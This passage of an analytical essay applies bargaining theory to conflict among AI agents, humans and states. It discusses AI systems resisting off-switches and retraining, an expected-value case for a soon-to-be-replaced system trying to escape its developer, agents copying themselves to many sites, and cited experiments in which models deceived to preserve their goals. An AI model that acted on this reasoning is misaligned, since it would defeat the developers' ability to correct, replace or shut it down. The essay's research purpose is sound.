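Reputation restrains states because others know who they are and will deal with them again. When Israel asked the United States to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007, George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because of the political reaction it would cause. Israel then bombed the reactor alone. Tingley's anonymous players had no reputation to protect, so the rates of conflict he found may be a better guide to AI agents that can hide their identity or start again under a new name than to agents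 with long public records.

An AI agent might also have only weeks to act, while states can have years. Israel bombed Osiraq about four years after first approaching Iran, and states can use that kind of time to inspect, negotiate and look for allies. Having so little time makes it harder to wait until a rival's breakthrough is imminent, because D may not be able to tell an imminent breakthrough from one that has already happened. D would then have to attack on weaker evidence or not attack at all.

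An agent's ability to copy and restore itself could change the result most. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site, whereas Iran had at least six important ones. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site, and the sites are independent, its chance of destroying all six is 53 percent. Under the same assumptions, its chance of destroying every copy of an agent stored in 20 separate places is 12 percent. Having many sites makes a programme much harder to end for good, but it does not guarantee safety, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's sites in June 2025.

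Backups also reduce what a successful attack is worth. In the raid example, a ten-round delay was worth about 2.4 to D. If R can restore itself and lose only one round, the raid is worth about 0.3. D would then have little reason to attempt it unless it would lose almost nothing by trying. But copies of the same software are less independent than factories, because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. An attacker that found the flaw might disable 20 copies as easily as one, along with any backup that R connected to the same network.

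## What changes when humans or states are among the parties?

The most detailed applications of Fearon's and Powell's theory to AI concern people facing AI systems and states racing to build them. Both cases differ from two AI agents facing each other, because people can decide whether to build a stronger system, and states have treaties, legislatures and long records of keeping or breaking their word.

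### Humanity as the declining side

In Goldstein's account of how AI and humanity could go to war, humanity is D and the AI systems are R. He considers only systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have no reason to bargain.

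Fast growth could make the period he describes short. Suppose the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, as in the earlier examples, and the AI systems' strength relative to humanity's doubles every four months. The AI systems' chance of winning would rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in less than three years. If their relative strength doubled every month, the same rise would take less than nine months.

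Goldstein expects power to shift for three reasons. Models become predictably more accurate as developers use more data and computing power, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Larger models sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly. And AI systems may speed up their own improvement by doing AI research.

Growth from scaling is easy to foresee, which in the model can give D a reason to attack, but people also control it. In the earlier examples, D could stop R's growth only by attacking or by getting R to agree, whereas humanity could stop training larger models. If humanity acted as a single party, it would not need to fight a preventive war over growth it was funding. Companies and governments keep funding that growth because they compete, and each gets much of the benefit of a stronger system while everyone shares the danger, so part of the commitment problem is among people.

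Sudden new abilities are harder to control. Goldstein thinks they may be among the most dangerous kinds of growth, citing Fearon's finding that parties can keep bargaining when power shifts smoothly. But that finding concerns shifts caused by the bargain itself. Growth that happens whatever the parties agree can lead D to attack even when it is gradual, as in the example where the rise is spread over four rounds.

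A sudden jump in the AI systems' power also gives people a reason to attack only if they expect it. Suppose that each year there is some chance of a permanent jump in the AI systems' probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, that a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the yearly discount factor δ is 0.95. Waiting is better for humanity unless the yearly chance of a jump is above about 19 percent, or about 7 percent if the AI systems would dictate terms afterwards. With δ at 0.99, these thresholds fall to 3.7 and 1.4 percent. Patient people might therefore have a reason to attack even if a breakthrough is fairly unlikely.

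Self-improvement matters most because it could take the decision about growth away from people, and it could also become the subject of the dispute. Goldstein argues that AI systems would want a right to improve themselves and would resist an off-switch, since both would affect how well they could pursue their goals. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right brings some shift in power, and he expects bargains over off-switches to be unusually difficult for the same reason.

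People may be able to get limited concessions from an AI system without a fight. Suppose the AI and humanity have equal chances of winning a fight, and people ask for an off-switch that would work some of the time. If the AI is very patient and makes the later offers, it would rather accept a switch that works up to half the time than fight. People could also ask for switches in a few data centres at a time, and by Fearon's argument about small concessions, the AI might accept each one, even if it ended up much weaker. But the AI would fight over a single switch that always works, unless people had installed it before the AI had any real chance of winning, which is a good reason to install one early.

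### Would Goldstein's remedies help?

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, partly because he expects people to be overconfident. Many may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so be certain that humans would win a conflict. Better tests would correct this and make it easier for both sides to agree on their current odds of winning. But the tests would also show people how quickly they were losing ground, which could persuade them to attack.

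He also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. This is the most direct remedy in the model because it removes the shift in power. It depends on companies and governments keeping to the cap while their competitors are tempted to break it.

Another group of remedies would limit the damage once a war had started. Both sides might prefer a limited war to a total one but fail to agree on where to stop. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

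States have often limited their wars by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that few such boundaries would mean the same thing to people and AI systems. For example, an AI system may have no cities or civilians of its own, so people couldn't offer to spare them in exchange for the safety of theirs. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster that people would destroy if the city were attacked.

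Two AI agents would find it easier to agree on limits to fighting, since both would have model files, backups and data centres. They might agree never to delete each other's last backup. But a limit like this could make war more likely. If it reduced the share of the prize that fighting destroys from a fifth to a tenth, a rise of 0.13 in R's chance of winning would be enough to make D attack, down from 0.28.

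Goldstein would also give AI systems varied designs so that they find it harder to unite against people. That might protect people but also make agreements between AI agents harder, because agents that reason differently would have more trouble checking each other's promises.

### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the present legal position, in which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can shut it down or retrain it at will, and the law will back the developer if the system resists. They model the result as a game in which people and AI systems each choose whether to attack:

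| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for AI |
| People hold back | 0 for people, 5,000 for AI | 3,000 each |

Conflict between people and AI systems is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of a first-strike advantage. Shutting a system down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little deterrence, because they already expect to be shut down.

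Salib and Goldstein think that a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either. People could not credibly promise to respect this right as AI systems grew more capable, and it would help AI systems only by making people worse off. The two sides also could not sign an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then buy a cancer treatment from an AI system, for example, and pay it in computing time. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would lose all future trade if they went to war.

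In Salib and Goldstein's game, holding back can be the best response to an opponent that holds back only if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, each side has to trust the other. If trade added 3,000, each side should hold back if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to do so. If trade added 10,000, about 11 percent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and think that granting the rights would itself signal that people intended to cooperate.

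Their game has no shift in power, though, and adding one weakens the argument. Suppose that, in the main example, trade adds to the prize in every round of peace and ends for good if the two sides fight. If D makes the later offers, trade worth about 9 percent of the prize per round is enough to prevent the attack. If R makes them, trade has to be worth more than five times the prize, because R will take nearly all the gains once it is strong. If the law could guarantee D half of the gains, about 54 percent of the prize would be enough.

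The proposal therefore relies on courts that can still protect people's share after AI systems have become stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even a very powerful AI, better than people at every task, could still gain by leaving some of the work to them, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. This gives the AI a reason to keep trading with people rather than destroy them. It doesn't ensure that people would like the terms of trade, and those terms are what D fears in Fearon's theory.

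Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect people if AI systems needed the energy that keeps people alive, or if people could not do anything useful. They also consider whether an AI could use its property to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. They answer that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would already have had a reason to attack, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. But they concede that people might have won the earlier conflict and would have no hope in the later one. For D, such a delay can be worse than an immediate fight. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous, which would require people to detect violations while they could still respond.

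Trade would probably do less to keep peace between similar AI agents. Two agents running on the same model have much the same skills, so they would gain less by dividing up work. They might also be able to replace a trading partner with a copy of themselves. Agents with different tools, data or access would have more reason to keep each other running.

### A system that expects to be replaced

An AI system can be gaining power relative to people in general while losing it relative to its own developer. Salib and Goldstein note that software companies routinely retire old products, and that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to its owner than a replacement with 80 percent overlap. If the old system cares about what happens after its retirement, it has limited time to resist.

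An AI system might try to escape its developer's control even if its chance of success is very low. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of escaping for good before it is replaced, and no chance afterwards. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, trying to escape is worth 0.04 of the prize per round on average. A system that expects nothing after it is replaced would therefore try, because it has nothing to lose.

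The developer could prevent this by promising the system something after its retirement. A fully credible promise of 4% of the prize per round would be enough, or 8% if the system thought there was an even chance that the developer would keep its promise. A system that needed only a tenth of the prize would accept 0.5%. The earlier proposals to pay risk-averse AI systems and to satisfy preferences that take few resources apply well here.

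A developer has little immediate reason to pay a system it has already switched off. But it will have to make similar deals with later systems. This gives it a reason to keep its word, provided those systems can find out how it treated their predecessors. They may doubt what they learn, because the developer controls much of what they read in training. A trustee or a court could hold the payment, although a system would still have to believe the trustee existed.

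Permanent payments would also add up. If every retired system got 0.04 of the prize forever, 25 generations would have a claim on all of it. Early systems could foresee that later ones would pressure the developer to stop paying. A fixed sum or a modest task with an end date would be more credible.

A deal with the successor itself is harder. When the old system has to decide whether to resist, its successor may still be in training and unable to promise anything. Only the developer can then promise on the successor's behalf, by agreeing to give it certain goals or limits.

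Some evidence suggests that current systems resist changes to their goals. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models used deception to preserve themselves or their goals. These results support the claim about motives, but they do not show that a system would weigh its odds now against its odds later, or that a promised payment would change its behaviour.

### A state too strong to punish

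States usually have some reason to keep promises, because other states can respond to a broken treaty with sanctions or by refusing future cooperation. Advanced AI could remove this reason if it made one state so strong that the others could no longer punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this a decisive strategic advantage, in which a state can get what it wants through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely.

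As a state's lead grows, it gains more by breaking a promise and others can punish it less. Suppose R has promised to take no more than 0.46 of the prize, and other states can impose a cost on it equal to their chance of winning. If R's chance of winning is 0.7, breaking the promise gains it 0.30 per round and costs it 0.30. If its chance is 0.95, it gains 0.50 and loses only 0.05. A promise that holds while R is moderately strong could therefore fail once R has a large lead.

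It is far from certain that AI could give any state such a lead. Patell and Guest cite several researchers who doubt it, partly because the leading state would have to reduce the damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. But rivals might attack merely because they believed such a lead was coming.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, and that knowing this would discourage states from trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies, and finally bomb data centres or threaten unrelated targets.

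They consider this the default situation, which would not require a treaty between states. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a reason for states to attack that is not in Fearon's model. A rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. A promise to share the benefits fairly would not reduce this risk, so a state might want to stop a rival's project even if it fully trusted the rival government.

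Sabotage, like the raids on nuclear sites discussed earlier, is easier to justify than war because the attacker loses less by it, but it may only cause a delay. In the earlier example where R can invest 1 to raise its chance of winning to 0.7, successful growth is worth about 6.1 to R when D makes the later offers. If D can delay that growth by ten rounds, it is still worth about 3.6, so R goes ahead even if it is certain that D will sabotage it once. To deter R, D must either delay the project by 36 rounds with a single act of sabotage or be able to repeat the sabotage whenever R tries again.

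Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like ordinary training failures, since these are less likely to lead to a wider conflict. But an attack will not deter R if R mistakes it for a software fault. They also want each side's willingness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so states would have to make a general threat convincing while hiding how they would carry it out. That may be possible, since intelligence agencies do something similar, but R could easily underestimate what D can do.

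Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states keep the arrangement stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres. Vulnerability is supposed to help keep the peace here because it lets D deter R from growing, whereas stronger defences help when R will grow regardless.

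Researchers disagree about how likely states are to attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In a 2025 article, Hendrycks and Khoja said that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article does not consider whether a leading state could deliberately earn that trust.

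The arrangement would transfer poorly to AI agents that can store copies of themselves in many places. It might still apply to an agent's next successor if training that successor required one very large cluster.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. Spending money to prove good intentions would not work, because an aggressive government would make any payment that a restrained one would. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 2, and an aggressive government would gain 10 by exploiting its lead. A restrained government would pay up to 2 to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would pay up to 12.

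A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful, because a government that keeps its word loses nothing. In this example, the penalty has to be at least 10 to restrain an aggressive government. Damage to the country's reputation would probably be too small a penalty, since voters might not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other states might no longer be able to.

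Rivals also have to worry about a state's future governments. Patell and Guest point out that leaders change, and a leader who is moderate today might become aggressive once domination is possible. AI agents pose a similar problem, since a developer can retrain or replace them.

The United States could begin with measures it already knows how to carry out. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, require Congress to approve a first strike, and increase oversight of secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest warn that new rules about AI weapons could also suggest that such weapons were on the way, which could alarm a rival the rules were meant to reassure.

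More ambitious proposals would back a promise not to attack with physical safeguards. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that disable important American assets if it strikes first. Each idea has serious problems. A country with powerful AI might seize the chips back or no longer need them, and either side might try to fool the sensors that detect an attack.

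It could also try to build AI systems that would refuse to help it destroy a rival. Rivals would have to check that those systems would refuse and that no secret systems lacked this limit. Each system would also have to refuse to build a successor without the limit. Patell and Guest add that even an ordinary-looking scientific discovery might lead to a weapon, so the limit might have to rule out much useful research.

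They think restraint is hardest to demonstrate when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead and wants to use it. A less certain rival needs less persuading. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent chance to each of three things: that such a lead is possible, that the United States will get it if so, and that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined danger is 34 percent, and lowering only the last estimate to 45 percent reduces it to 22 percent. If the rival would otherwise get 0.7 of the prize in every later round, that reduction is just enough to keep it from attacking in the main example.

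A leader that promises not to destroy a rival can still demand much better terms. In the main example, D needs about 54 percent of the prize in every later round, so a guarantee of survival alone would not stop it from attacking. Such a guarantee might be enough between nuclear powers, because D would hold back for a guarantee of about 2 percent if a war would destroy nine tenths of the prize. The narrow promise that Patell and Guest propose is therefore more useful between states that can devastate each other than between AI agents that could take over a rival's machines almost undamaged.

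### The three pairings compared

| | Speed of the shift | Ability to commit | Ability to observe growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and AI | Could be weeks or less if software alone decides a fight | Could be very good if agents can verify each other's code, but successors may escape the promise | Large data centres are visible, better algorithms may not be |
| Humans and AI | As fast as AI progress, though people still control chips and training | People have courts and reputations but may lose the power to enforce a deal | Developers can test and inspect their systems, which have less control over what they learn about people |
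| State and state | Usually years, but AI could shorten this | Treaties, legislatures and nuclear retaliation help, unless one side gains a decisive lead | Spies and satellites help with data centres, less with algorithms |

People have the strongest position early on, because they can inspect an AI system and decide whether to train it further. They could gradually lose that advantage by leaving more research to AI systems, without ever making a decision that looked like giving it up. States have more time and more practice at bargaining, and the likely damage from a major war gives them a strong reason to settle. AI agents might one day be able to make more credible promises than people or states can, but they may have to make promises before anyone has built a way to verify them.

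These conflicts could also affect one another. If a state disabled a rival's data centre, it might weaken some of the AI agents running there and leave others relatively stronger. An agent that expected such an attack would have reason to move copies of itself elsewhere beforehand, and its developer might take that as an attempt to escape.
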